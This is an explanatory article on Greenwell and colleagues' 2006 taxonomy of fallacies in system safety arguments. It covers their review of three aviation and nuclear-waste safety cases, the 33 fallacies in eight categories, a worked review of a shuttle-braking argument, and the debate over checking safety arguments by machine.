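# The Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments

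## What safety cases are, and how three were checked for fallacies

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) lists 33 common reasoning errors in eight categories, for people who write or review safety cases and may never have studied logic. William Greenwell and John Knight, computer scientists at the University of Virginia, wrote it with Jacob Pease, a graduate student of philosophy there, and Michael Holloway, who worked on system safety and accident analysis at NASA's Langley Research Center.

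### Claims, evidence and two kinds of fallacy

Safety cases spread in Europe as regulators shifted from requiring compliance with prescriptive codes to requiring developers and operators to argue, with evidence, that their systems were safe enough (Kelly, 2003). Safety cases are one kind of assurance case, a wider class that also covers security and other properties.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an argument as a connected series of claims meant to establish one overall claim. Each claim rests on further claims or, at the lowest level, on evidence. In a small example from *Safety Case Development*, the claim is that a design with two parallel lanes meets the safety requirements, as long as the lanes fail independently. The evidence is reliability calculations for the hardware and an analysis of failures that could disable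 both lanes at once.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a tree. A claim is a "goal", an item of evidence is a "solution", and a "strategy" describes the inference that joins a goal to the goals beneath it. Readers can pick one link and check whether the lower boxes support the upper one. GSN's rules cover only which kinds of box may connect to each other. The text inside the boxes is ordinary language, so a diagram can follow every rule and still contain a bad inference.

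Engineers can rarely deduce that a system is safe. In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion, as in "all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal". In an inductive argument, true premises make the conclusion likely, but new evidence can still overturn it. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* gives an inductive step that most safety arguments contain in some form: the team searched adequately for hazards and acceptably manages every hazard it found, so all hazards are acceptably managed. An accident from an unlisted hazard would refute the conclusion. A writer can make the step deductive by changing the first premise to "the team found every hazard", but the argument for that premise will be inductive, so the conclusion will still be uncertain.

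A fallacy is a faulty step of reasoning that can pass for a sound one. Formal fallacies are visible in an argument's form alone. One example is "If the low-altitude alarm sounds, the aircraft is too low. The alarm is silent, so the aircraft is not too low." This argument has the form "if P then Q; not P; so not Q", which is faulty whatever P and Q stand for. Logicians call this error denying the antecedent, and it is one of the stock examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

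To spot an informal fallacy, a reader has to consider what the terms mean and what the world is like. In Graydon's example, banks are next to rivers, the Desert Bank is a bank, and so the Desert Bank is next to a river. The form is valid, and Prolog, a logic programming language, derives the conclusion, but a human reader sees at once that "bank" has changed its meaning. Most of what can go wrong in a safety case is informal, because so much of the argument is inductive and in plain words.

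### The accident analyses behind the study

The silent alarm has a real counterpart in the crash of Korean Air flight 801, which flew into a hill on Guam on 6 August 1997 while approaching the airport. Only 26 of the 254 people on board survived. In *What Should Aviation Safety Incidents Teach Us?*, Greenwell and Knight examined the minimum safe altitude warning system, ground software that alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft is too low. At Guam it covered a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles. It raised many nuisance alarms, so local managers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) silenced it within 54 nautical miles of the circle's center. That left a ring one nautical mile wide, less than 4% of the original area.

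The setting, which took effect in February 1995, was supposed to be temporary. An FAA inspector noted it that July as an "informational" item but made no recommendation, and the next recorded evaluation, in May 1997, missed it. After the crash, investigators simulated the approach with the quiet zone removed, and the system gave a warning 64 seconds before impact. The US accident investigation board thought that was enough time for the controllers to call the crew and for the crew to act.

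Greenwell and Knight traced the problem to the way the FAA handled changes. Aviation relies on several barriers against flying into the ground, including the landing instruments, the cockpit warnings, the crew's checks on one another and the controllers' alarm. Any one of them can prevent the accident, and the chance that all of them fail together is extremely small if they fail randomly and independently. At Guam, the alarm had been deliberately silenced, and the radio signal that guides pilots down to that runway was already out of service. The FAA had let individual sites reconfigure the alarm without assessing how each change affected the safety case it supported.

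In *Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle* (2004), Greenwell, Strunk and Knight turned this sort of inquiry into a general framework for finding flaws in a safety argument after a failure, again using an air traffic control system as the example. By 2006, Greenwell and colleagues reasoned that a safety case accounts for the risk from events its writers anticipated. If the system then fails through an event nobody anticipated, the case must have been defective, because its estimate of the total risk left that event out. Some of these defects are gaps in knowledge. They suspected that others are faulty inferences, which are dangerous because they make people overconfident, wrongly believing that the design has removed a fault or will tolerate it.

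The Guam example on its own is fairly weak support for that suspicion. The problem there was an unexamined change to a working system, and nobody has identified a written argument that contained the faulty step. Finding out whether fallacies were common in safety arguments required reading some of those arguments.

### Three safety cases, two reviewers

*The Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* examines three of the eight public safety arguments its authors found. The eight came from fields that included automotive engineering, commuter rail and nuclear engineering, and the three were chosen because their organisation made them possible to follow without expert knowledge of the field. Two authors read all three separately, highlighting passages where the reasoning looked faulty and noting briefly what was wrong. They then pooled their notes and agreed on which ones described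 real fallacies. They took the names of the fallacies from T. Edward Damer's textbook *Attacking Faulty Reasoning*.

Two of the three cases came from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The first concerned a plan to cut the vertical distance between aircraft from 2,000 feet to 1,000 at altitudes between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet. This "reduced vertical separation minimum" would create six new flight levels. Eurocontrol had to show that the technical risk would stay at or below 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours (Parry, *RVSM in Europe*, 2002). The safety case was to combine a hazard assessment, estimates of collision risk and the safety plans of the participating states (Eurocontrol, *European Programme for Implementation of Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)*, 2001). It was mostly prose, but a nine-page appendix set out the argument in GSN, and the reviewers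 read only that appendix to keep the work manageable.

The second Eurocontrol document was a preliminary study of whether a single safety case could cover the whole airspace of the member states. The reviewers read two pages of GSN, which held two separate arguments for the same top claim, that the airspace is safe. The remaining case was a Swiss argument that a rock formation called the Opalinus Clay is stable enough for a radioactive waste store to meet its safety requirements for at least the next ten million years. It ran to 22 pages of bulleted prose.

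The reviewers agreed on 45 fallacies in all. The table lists Greenwell and colleagues' counts by type, with a short explanation of each of Damer's names.

| Fallacy | What goes wrong | Vertical separation | Opalinus Clay | Whole airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | The premises do not bear on the claim | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Fallacious use of language | The wording is ambiguous or misleading | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
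| Red herring | Irrelevant material distracts from the claim | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Omission of key evidence | Evidence that the claim needs is missing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Hasty inductive generalisation | There is too little evidence for the claim | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | The premises support some other conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fallacy of composition | The parts are sound, so the whole must be | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
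| Total | | 29 | 2 | 14 | 45 |

None of the seven types is strictly formal, as Graydon later pointed out.

Both reviewers thought the Opalinus Clay case the most compelling of the three. One found nothing wrong with it, and the other found three faults, one of which the pair later withdrew. The criticisms the paper describes are mild. For instance, a panel of experts chose which scenarios to analyse, but the case does not mention any scenarios the panel rejected or explain why it rejected them. The case also describes its treatment of uncertainty as pessimistic or conservative without giving evidence for this. The whole-airspace study had a more basic omission, since neither of its arguments dealt with what happens between one region and the next.

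Fallacies per page are a poor basis for comparing the cases, because a page of diagram and a page of prose hold different amounts of argument. The vertical separation case has about three fallacies per page, the whole-airspace study seven, and the Swiss case one in every eleven pages. The two aviation cases shared an organisation as well as a notation, GSN, so the notation may not explain their higher rates. Three cases are too few to show whether GSN leads people to make bad inferences or only makes those inferences easier to spot.

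### Four premises about flight-crew training

"Using the wrong reasons" is the largest entry in the table, and Greenwell and colleagues illustrate it with part of the vertical separation case. Pilots needed training for the new procedures, and the case claims that "there is sufficient direct evidence of [flight crew] training design validity". The diagram gives four premises for this claim. Three of them state that some aspect of the training programme has a specification, and only the fourth concerns whether the training design is valid.

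Readers can easily miss the difference between specified and valid training in a diagram full of similar wording. A syllabus can state the topics, the hours and the pass mark, and still teach pilots the wrong thing. Evidence of validity would have to connect the training to what pilots must do in the new airspace. It could be a simulator trial in which trained crews carried out the new procedures correctly, or a check of the syllabus against the list of hazards. Confirming that the syllabus exists, even on three separate sheets, does not show that the training is valid.

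The three premises are necessary for the claim, because nobody can validate a training design that hasn't been specified. But the claim was that the evidence is sufficient, and these premises may not come close to that. The fallacy doesn't show that the training was bad or even that the claim was false, since the fourth premise might have been enough to support the claim alone. It does make the support look about four times as strong as it is, so a hurried reviewer may not look hard at the fourth premise, which is the one that matters.

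### How far the counts can be trusted

Fifteen of the 16 instances of "using the wrong reasons" are the same inference repeated. Counting that inference once leaves 15 distinct fallacies in the vertical separation case and reduces the study's total from 45 to 31. Ambiguous or misleading language then becomes the most common type, with 10. Both counts are defensible, since anyone repairing the document would have to fix the step in all fifteen places, but the smaller count better shows how many different mistakes engineers make.

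The reviewers also disagreed a good deal. Of the 45 fallacies on the agreed list, reviewer A had flagged 27 and reviewer B 26, so only 8 were flagged by both. (This overlap is calculated from the published tables and does not appear in the paper.) Part of the gap arose because A marked the repeated inference the first few times and then chose to ignore it, while B marked every instance. If A had also marked every instance, the overlap would have been 19 of 45, still under half.

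Other differences can't be explained that way. In the vertical separation case, each reviewer objected to two pieces of ambiguous language, but not the same two. A found five types of fallacy there and B found three, which the paper suggests may be because A had more background in logic. The paper notes that it used two reviewers to collect a fuller set of fallacies, not to measure consistency. The result still matters to anyone who relies on a single reviewer, because two people who knew the subject each missed a large share of what they later agreed was wrong.

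All three cases contained reasoning that two informed readers, after discussion, agreed was faulty. That may be enough for people deciding whether a list of fallacies would be worth having, but it doesn't show how common fallacies are. Greenwell and colleagues concluded that the study supported their hypothesis that fallacies are "prevalent" in safety arguments, and an earlier version of the work, by Greenwell, Holloway and Knight (2005), called their frequency "significant". The evidence for these claims is limited. The sample was small, and the authors chose the three cases for readability from the eight that were public. Two of the authors, who expected to find fallacies, did the reviewing. The study also gives no error rate, because nobody counted the sound inferences. Twenty-nine bad steps would be alarming among sixty but much less so among six hundred.

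"The Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments" also cautions that the two Eurocontrol documents were preliminary, but says it was still right to examine them so that somebody could deal with the fallacies before implementation. This is fair for the whole-airspace study but odd for the vertical separation safety case, which Parry reports was the basis for the July 2001 decision by Eurocontrol's governing council to go ahead. By October 2004 the Flight Safety Foundation (2004) was passing on Eurocontrol's figures for the fuel that the change had saved. Aircraft had been flying 1,000 feet apart over Europe for more than four years when the paper came out in 2006.

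As the study states, it examined the form of the arguments and not the systems themselves, so its findings don't show whether those aircraft were safe. Checking whether the boxes in a nine-page diagram support one another also could not settle a separate dispute over the same safety case. In *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin objected that Eurocontrol could not have the data to back its estimate of collision risk. To be confident by statistics alone of no more than one collision in 200 to 400 million flight hours, one needs roughly that many hours of experience, which at the traffic levels of the time meant 10 to 20 years of European flying. Eurocontrol had a couple of days of radar data, rearranged to imitate the new spacing, and a short record since the change. Its managers told Ladkin that he had misunderstood both the argument and the data.

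## The thirty-three fallacies and their eight categories

Greenwell and colleagues started from general catalogues of fallacies and cut those that seemed unlikely to appear in a safety argument. They wanted broader coverage than the three safety cases alone could provide, since a checklist drawn only from those would have had seven entries.

### From five catalogues to one list

Greenwell and colleagues used five catalogues. Damer's textbook had already supplied the names for the study. The others were Gary Curtis's website The Fallacy Files, an earlier version of Bradley Dowden's *Fallacies* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Madsen Pirie's *The Book of the Fallacy* and Trudy Govier's textbook *A Practical Study of Argument*. Together the five had 339 entries, but many fallacies appeared in more than one. The table shows what Greenwell and colleagues removed from Damer's book and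 from all five together (the second column adds up their separate figures).

| Step | Damer | All five |
|---|---|---|
| Entries at the start | 60 | 339 |
| Emotional appeals | −7 | −25 |
| Malicious fallacies | −9 | −47 |
| Formal and syllogistic fallacies | −7 | −48 |
| Causal fallacies | −4 | −12 |
| Other exclusions | −7 | −69 |
| Near-duplicates merged | −8 | −34 |
| Entries left | 18 | 104 |

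The authors dropped emotional appeals, which work through fear or outrage, and malicious fallacies, which involve wilful deception, because they assumed that safety arguments contain neither. One malicious fallacy is attacking a "straw man", a distorted version of an opponent's argument. They also dropped formal fallacies, because engineers can write a purely deductive argument in symbols and have a machine check it. They dropped causal fallacies, except for inferring a cause from a correlation, because safety arguments rarely try to show that one event caused another.

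The largest cut, 69 entries, depended most on judgement. Two of the authors went through the remaining entries individually and removed those they thought unlikely to appear in a safety argument. The paper names ten of these and gives reasons for removing three.

Greenwell and colleagues reduced the 104 remaining entries, which overlapped heavily, to 33 fallacies, an average of about three entries per fallacy. They took the overlap as a sign that philosophers broadly agree on which fallacies typically occur. But the catalogues share a tradition that goes back to Aristotle's list of thirteen, so their agreement may reflect the errors logicians teach more than the errors engineers make. The agreement among philosophers is also limited. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which now lists 231 names, describes the classification of fallacies as "in dispute".

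### The full list

The 2006 paper explains only eight of the 33 entries, marked with a dagger below. For the rest, it refers readers to a separate document, "Safety-argument fallacy taxonomy", which no longer seems to be publicly available. The other definitions in the table therefore follow the standard catalogues. A few names, such as "faith in probability" and "suppressed quantification", are missing even from the Encyclopedia's long list, so the table gives their most natural reading.

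| Category | Fallacy | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | Circular argument† | The claim is one of its own premises |
| | Circular definition† | A definition makes the claim trivially true |
| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant premise | A premise has no bearing on the claim |
| | Verbose argument | Surplus material hides a weak point |
| Fallacious appeals | Appeal to common practice | "Everyone does it this way" |
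| | Appeal to improper/anonymous authority | The authority is unnamed, untrustworthy or from another field |
| | Appeal to money | High cost counts as proof of quality |
| | Appeal to novelty | Newness counts as proof of quality |
| | Association fallacy | Something gets credit or blame for its associations |
| | Genetic fallacy | A claim stands or falls by its origin |
| Mathematical fallacies | Faith in probability | A very unlikely event counts as impossible |
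| | Gambler's fallacy | Past results supposedly change the odds of an independent event |
| | Insufficient sample size | There are too few cases |
| | Pseudo-precision | A figure is more exact than the data allow |
| | Unrepresentative sample | The cases differ from those the claim covers |
| Unsupported assertions | Arguing from ignorance† | A lack of evidence against the claim counts as evidence for it |
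| | Unjustified comparison | A comparison skips over differences that matter |
| | Unjustified distinction | Similar things get different treatment for no good reason |
| Anecdotal arguments | Correlation implies causation | Two things occur together, so one must cause the other |
| | Damning the alternatives | Faults in other options count as support for this one |
| | Destroying the exception | A general rule stretches to a case that is an exception |
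| | Destroying the rule | An exceptional case becomes the basis for a general rule |
| | False dichotomy | The argument allows two options when there are more |
| Omission of key evidence | Omission of key evidence† | Evidence that the claim needs is missing |
| | Fallacious composition† | The parts have a property, so the whole must have it |
| | Fallacious division† | The whole has a property, so the parts must have it |
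| | Ignoring available counter-evidence† | Existing evidence against the claim gets no answer |
| | Oversimplification† | Nobody has shown that a model matches the real system |
| Linguistic fallacies | Ambiguity | A phrase has more than one possible meaning |
| | Equivocation | A term changes its meaning partway through |
| | Suppressed quantification | The claim could cover all cases or only some |
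| | Vacuous explanation | The explanation only restates what needs explaining |
| | Vagueness | A term is too imprecise to test |

Some of the fallacies that look too crude for an engineering document take a less obvious form there. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, point out that the "authority" in a safety case may be a committee, a standard, a set of "best practices" or the pedigree of an earlier system. The usual mistake is to rely on one of these outside its area of competence. Yuan and colleagues also suggest that the 1996 failure of the Ariane 5 rocket could have resulted from a faulty analogy in its safety cases. On this list, that would be an unjustified comparison, which argues that a new system will work because it is like an earlier one that worked.

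### Why the authors dropped Damer's division

Greenwell and colleagues first sorted the fallacies under three of Damer's headings. Relevance fallacies use premises that have no bearing on the claim, acceptability fallacies use inherently faulty inferences, and sufficiency fallacies offer too little evidence. The headings come from Damer's general theory, which defines a fallacy as a violation of one or more of the criteria for a good argument (Damer, 2009). The sixth edition of *Attacking Faulty Reasoning* (2009) lists five criteria: relevance, acceptability, sufficiency, a well-formed structure, and an effective rebuttal of criticism.

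Damer's headings, such as "relevance" and "sufficiency", work well for explaining why an argument is bad, but a reviewer usually starts without knowing whether it is bad. A reviewer reading a paragraph that cites test results can't choose a heading to look under without already having some idea of the fault. The headings also didn't match the types of argument that safety cases contain.

Another problem was that some fallacies fit more than one heading. Damer puts composition under acceptability, but evidence about how the parts interact can repair it, which suggests a sufficiency fallacy. The heading matters because it points to a remedy, which is to remove a premise if it is irrelevant and to add evidence if there is too little. For the flight-crew argument in the vertical separation case, the advice could be either to delete the three premises about specifications or to keep them and add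 evidence that the training works.

Greenwell and colleagues therefore grouped the fallacies by the type of argument in which they occur. A reviewer can see that an argument relies on statistics without knowing whether the statistics are sound. Suppose a safety case concludes that a pump is reliable because it ran for 400 hours of testing without trouble. The reviewer turns to the five mathematical fallacies and asks whether 400 hours are enough and whether the test conditions resembled normal use. If the argument cites a regulator or a standard, the reviewer turns to the fallacious appeals. Only the linguistic fallacies need checking in every argument, because any argument in ordinary language can contain them.

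By contrast, The Fallacy Files arranges its entries as a tree, with narrower fallacies beneath broader ones. That suits someone studying how fallacies relate to one another, but it gives a reviewer no obvious place to start.

The new grouping only partly achieves its aim. "Mathematical fallacies" and "fallacious appeals" correspond to recognisable types of argument, and "anecdotal arguments" more or less does. "Circular reasoning", "unsupported assertions" and "omission of key evidence" are faults, so a reviewer who can place an argument under one of them has already found something wrong with it. For omissions, the paper suggests checking any argument that follows an accepted pattern for evidence that the pattern requires and the argument lacks. This doesn't help with an argument that follows no standard pattern.

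### Arguing from ignorance

The 2006 paper prints only this entry in full. The entry's example is a safety argument that all credible hazards have been identified, because "no evidence exists that any other hazards pose a threat" to safe operation. The argument mentions no attempt to find such evidence. If nobody looked for further hazards, the lack of evidence for them does very little to support the claim.

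However, an argument is not fallacious under this definition if it cites a "sufficiently-exhaustive search for counter-evidence" that found none. In Graydon's example, a householder opens her garage, sees no car and concludes that there is no car inside. Her argument also relies on an absence of evidence, but it is sound, and we should trust its conclusion as far as we trust her search.

The search must be thorough and also of a kind that would reveal the thing if it were there, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes both conditions. A look around the garage would show whether there was a car in it, but not whether there was a gas leak. The second condition mattered for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. Its safety case had classed fuel leaks as "improbable" on the basis of past incident data.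 *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* (Yuan and Kelly, 2011) relays two criticisms from the official inquiry: the database might not have captured every minor leak, and maintenance staff thought that leaks from fuel couplings were far more frequent than the data suggested. If the database missed many leaks, its low count was weak evidence that leaks were improbable.

Even reviewers who know the exception can misapply it. One of the two reviewers reported an argument from ignorance in the Swiss radioactive waste case, but both later agreed that the reasoning was valid. The paper does not identify the passage, which may have been the assumption that future people who disturb the site will have only present-day technology or moderate developments of it. The authors comment that this assumption is hard to avoid, although unforeseen inventions could undermine it. Another candidate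 is the statement that "no issues have been identified that have the potential to compromise safety", which closely resembles the paper's example of the fallacy. But after a long programme of geological investigation, that statement could be a fair report of the findings.

So a reviewer can't identify this fallacy from the wording alone. The reviewer has to judge how well the team searched and how thorough a search the claim needs, because the definition doesn't specify what counts as "sufficiently". Yuan and Kelly consider this a general weakness of fallacy lists, since many instances of the traditional fallacies look like good arguments. They prefer templates for sound arguments, each with questions attached. For the argument that a system is safe because its developers have dealt with every identified hazard, the first question is how complete the list of hazards is.

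They illustrate this with a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm in September 1993. Because braking in the air is dangerous, a safety feature prevented the brakes from working until the aircraft was down on both wheels. Crosswinds had tilted the aircraft, so it touched down on one wheel, and the brakes did not work for about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the runway into an earth bank and caught fire. The designers had not thought of a landing on one wheel.

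### Regions that are safe one at a time

Fallacious composition is easier to recognise, and it is the only type of fallacy on which the two reviewers fully agreed. Both marked the same two instances in the study of European airspace. One argument there was that the whole airspace is safe because each region is safe.

The trouble arises when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. For example, a controller may send an aircraft across the boundary at 33,000 feet when the next controller already has one at that height near the crossing point. Each controller has kept the aircraft in their own region properly apart, but these two may now be on course to meet. Even good evidence of separation inside each region doesn't show that aircraft will stay apart during a handover.

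The repair is to add a premise. Yuan and Kelly's template for arguing from parts to a whole requires the writer to claim both that each function is safe and that "there are no hazardous interactions between functions". They apply it to an aircraft engine controller with three functions: managing fuel, operating the thrust reverser and communicating with the airframe. Supporting the second claim may be most of the work, because three functions make three pairs to check, ten make 45, and some hazards arise only when three or more functions interact.

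Inferring a property of the whole from its parts is sometimes valid. If every component of a machine is made of steel, so is the machine. As Graydon notes, the inference is a fallacy only where the parts can interact in a way that affects the property. A reviewer must know the system to judge whether they can, which is one reason a theorem prover cannot review the argument on its own.

### Circular arguments and the rule against formal fallacies

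The list opens with circular argument, although Greenwell and colleagues had excluded formal fallacies. Graydon reports that the 2005 edition of Damer's textbook names eight formal fallacies, including "begging the question", the usual name for circular argument. It fits the usual test for a formal fallacy, since a reader can see that C appears as both premise and conclusion without knowing what C stands for. In the sixth edition, Damer places "arguing in a circle" in the same chapter as the formal fallacy of denying the antecedent. Greenwell and colleagues removed seven formal fallacies from Damer's book, one fewer than Graydon counts, which also suggests that one stayed on their list.

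Other writers classify begging the question differently. Yuan and colleagues treat it as an acceptability fallacy because a circular argument offers its own conclusion as evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "formal fallacy" only for reasoning that is not deductively valid, and begging the question is valid because a conclusion C follows from the premise C.

This last point is a good reason to keep the entry, although the paper doesn't give it. The argument for leaving out formal fallacies was that a machine could catch them. A program that checks only for validity would accept "C, therefore C". Another program could trace the links of an argument and look for loops, but it would need to recognise the same claim in different words. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a system is said to be safe because its process meets a standard, and the evidence that the process meets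 the standard is that the system is safe. In a long document, the two halves may be many pages apart. A circular definition is even harder to spot. If a safety case defines "acceptably safe" as "built according to the safety plan", proof that the team followed the plan establishes the top claim, even if the plan was poor.

The rule against formal fallacies leaves a gap. Engineers can write a deductive argument in symbols and check it by machine, but most safety arguments are written in plain English and never checked this way. Denying the antecedent is among the excluded fallacies, so a reviewer who met the inference "the alarm is silent, so the aircraft is not too low" would find no entry for it. None of the 45 fallacies in the authors' study was strictly formal, which counts in favour of the exclusion.

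### What else is missing

The list also omits two types of fallacy that the reviewers found in the vertical separation case: hasty inductive generalisation (four instances) and drawing the wrong conclusion (three). Greenwell and colleagues say they left out hasty generalisation because its definition, too little evidence for the claim, is broad enough to cover most of the other fallacies. That is a sensible reason to prefer narrower entries such as "insufficient sample size", but "omission of key evidence" is almost as broad and appears on the list twice, as a category and as an entry.

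They give no reason for leaving out "drawing the wrong conclusion". Perhaps they thought "irrelevant premise" covered it, since premises that support a different conclusion are, to that extent, the wrong premises for this one. The flight-crew argument would fit either description.

The taxonomy also omits the fallacy of confusing a necessary condition with a sufficient one. Damer classes it as a causal fallacy, and the authors had removed most of those. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless include it among the fallacies to look for in safety arguments. In their example, a claim that the hazards have been mitigated needs evidence both that the team identified all of them and that it mitigated the ones on its list.

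The exclusions that depend on good faith are harder to assess. Many of the malicious fallacies, such as personal attacks, need an opponent, and a safety case rarely has one. Wishful thinking means arguing that a claim is true because somebody wants it to be, for example that a valve must be reliable because the launch date depends on it. The taxonomy excludes it because such an argument is very unlikely to appear *explicitly* in a safety case. However, an engineer under pressure might stop looking for faults too early and write down only the favourable results.

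A reviewer could still catch the result under another name, such as "ignoring available counter-evidence" or "arguing from ignorance", so the list does not need to cover motives in those cases, and a reviewer can seldom see them anyway. The assumption of good faith matters more when evidence is missing altogether. A reader who trusts the writers will treat a gap as an oversight and ask them to fill it, while a reader who suspects deception will look for evidence from somebody else. The list includes no guidance on when to look for outside evidence, and the study of three safety cases could not show how often this is necessary, because the reviewers judged only the reasoning on the page.

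Greenwell and colleagues accept that some of the excluded fallacies may prove common enough to include, and that there may be others that they didn't consider and the five catalogues don't list. Users can therefore add fallacies to any category, add new categories that don't overlap with the existing ones, or put forms specific to one industry under the general entries. They expected some additions to come from accident investigations. Hasty generalisation and drawing the wrong conclusion would be natural candidates, since their own reviewers had already found seven examples.

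## Finding fallacies in practice, and the UL 4600 standard

The review that Greenwell and colleagues outline takes the eight categories in the order of the list.

### A review, step by step

Suppose the safety case for a driverless shuttle bus contains this argument: "The emergency braking is adequate. It meets the established braking standard for buses, and it stopped the shuttle in all 50 track tests. The sensor, the software and the brakes have each passed their own acceptance tests." A reviewer would go through it like this.

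1. Check the structure for circularity. No premise repeats the claim. But if the safety case defines "adequate" as "passes the acceptance tests", the definition makes the claim trivially true.
2. Check that the premises are relevant, especially in a long argument. All three have some bearing on braking. A page about the brake supplier's awards would not.
3. Check any appeal to a standard, a regulator or a common practice. A bus standard may assume that a human driver decides when to brake. It would then support a claim about the brakes but not about the sensor or the software.
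4. Check the statistics. A system that failed on 5% of occasions would still pass 50 tests in a row about one time in thirteen.
5. Look for unsupported or anecdotal claims, and ask where they might not hold. Fifty stops on a dry track leave out rain, darkness and a child stepping out from behind a parked car.
6. If the argument follows an accepted pattern, check that nothing is missing from it. This one argues from parts to a whole, so it needs a premise about how the parts interact.
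7. Check for vague or ambiguous terms. "Stopped the shuttle" could mean that it stopped before reaching the obstacle, or only that it stopped.

Answering most of these questions depends more on knowing about brakes and buses than on knowing logic. The list helps a reviewer ask them, but a reviewer who knows nothing about bus standards could complete step 3 without noticing anything wrong.

### Three uses and a planned experiment

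Greenwell and colleagues intended the list for people who write safety cases, people who review them before acceptance, and people who investigate failures. The third use is part of what they call the "enhanced safety-case lifecycle". After a systemic failure, investigators search the safety argument for fallacies that may have contributed, and the developers repair the argument. Any new type of fallacy goes onto the list so that other developers and regulators can learn from it.

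Unlike reviewers, investigators can tell from the accident which part of the argument to distrust. After a shuttle has hit someone in the rain, it is easy to see that the track tests were unrepresentative. So even if the list explained past failures, that would be weak evidence that it helps people prevent new ones.

Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials to test whether the taxonomy helps people find fallacies. Students and professional engineers would read a set of safety arguments and mark the fallacious ones, and the experimenters would compare the scores of a group using the taxonomy with a control group's. An earlier demonstration, in the group's 2005 technical report, could not answer this question. It applied that year's version of the taxonomy to the three safety cases they had already studied.

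A fair trial of a fallacy checklist would have to count false alarms as well as fallacies found. The checklist could help people find more fallacies just by making them more suspicious, and they would then reject sound arguments too. The experimenters would also need an agreed set of right answers, which may be hard to produce, given that two informed reviewers flagged such different passages in the original study.

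### The dispute over proof checkers

An alternative to training reviewers is to write the argument in logical symbols and let software check that the conclusion follows. Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed some version of this for safety, security or similar arguments. Six stated or implied that machine checking would justify greater confidence in the conclusion, but none gave substantial evidence. Only one tried to show that safety cases contain errors a machine could catch, by citing the 2006 study. Graydon replied that none of the seven types of fallacy in that study is strictly formal, so checking the form of an argument would not reliably catch them.

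His Desert Bank example shows how such an error goes undetected. Besides the two facts about banks, the Prolog program contains a rule that anything belonging to a kind of thing next to a river is itself next to a river. Prolog finds that the Desert Bank is a "bank" and that banks are next to rivers, so it returns "true".

Every step of the proof follows the rules, but the programmer had already made an error by using one symbol for both a business and the side of a river. With two symbols the proof would fail, and the programmer would use two only after noticing the ambiguity. In the shuttle's safety case, the brake engineers might measure "response time" from the moment the software sends its command, while the sensor engineers measure it from the moment an obstacle appears. If both figures appear under one name, the proof will treat them as the same quantity.

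Machine checking is similarly limited for the other types of fallacy. For example, a writer can assert a rule that software meets its deadlines if it has passed a code review and unit tests. A proof checker will apply that rule even though the review and tests may not show how fast the software runs. Red herrings are a partial exception because irrelevant premises don't affect a proof checker's result, unless the writer adds a rule that relies on them.

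John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argued for machine checking in papers published in 2010 and 2013, which Graydon quotes at length. Expert reviewers are scarce, and Rushby wanted to save them for the parts of an argument that need judgement. Software would check the logic of the rest. Reviewers could also experiment with the argument by removing an assumption and seeing whether the proof still works. Theorem provers had exposed subtle flaws in Rushby's own proofs about software.

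The two sides disagree most about whether people can judge the premises and leave the logic to a machine, as Rushby proposes. Graydon objects that people often can't judge a premise without knowing its role in the argument. For example, engineers may have timed a program on the assumption that nothing interrupts it. The resulting error may not matter if the argument needs only a rough figure, but it could be disastrous if a brake command has to arrive within a few milliseconds. Removing the premise would show which conclusions depend on it, but Graydon points out that Rushby doesn't explain how to judge evidence when the error is a matter of degree.

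Rushby concedes that logic cannot capture probabilistic claims, expert judgement or lists that may be incomplete, such as hazard lists. He also says that the value of formal checking depends on whether unsound logic is a significant problem in real safety cases, and he called his 2013 proposals "deliberately speculative". Graydon concedes that software might speed up reviews and find formal fallacies more reliably, and that nobody knows how well human reviewers spot them.

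That last concession weakens the evidence from the 2006 study, in which two people reading by eye found no formal fallacies in three safety cases. They could have missed the kind of formal error that people tend to overlook and a proof checker is designed to catch. Graydon suggests an experiment in which one group looks only for informal fallacies and another looks for both kinds, while the researchers record the time taken and the formal fallacies missed. He would also measure how much harder symbolic logic makes safety cases to read, because many of the managers and mechanical engineers who use them have never learned it. Even if formal checking did well in these experiments, somebody would still have to read the whole argument for informal fallacies.

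### Software that looks for missing premises

Yuan and colleagues tried to make software detect some informal fallacies as well. They used the Eurocontrol whole-airspace study to develop a small vocabulary of logical symbols so that a program could recognise common types of safety argument and find what was missing from each. To detect fallacious composition, the program would look for an argument that a system is safe because its parts are safe, then check whether it included a premise that the parts do not interact. To detect an appeal to an improper authority, it would look up the cited standard in a database of the fields where each standard applies.

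This method would find the gap in step 6 of the shuttle review. The writer could then stop the warning by adding the line "the parts do not interact" without evidence. Someone also has to translate the safety case into symbols, and a careless translation could hide an ambiguity or introduce one. A careful translation might be useful in itself, because the writer has to choose between separate symbols for "safe" and "reliable".

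Yuan and colleagues described methods for detecting six fallacies, expected similar methods to work for two more, and left another ten for later. They added fallacy detection to an existing review tool but reported no detection rate. They acknowledged not having evaluated the method adequately and suggested running it on the safety cases from the 2006 study to see whether it found the known fallacies. The whole-airspace study would be an easy test, since the vocabulary came from it.

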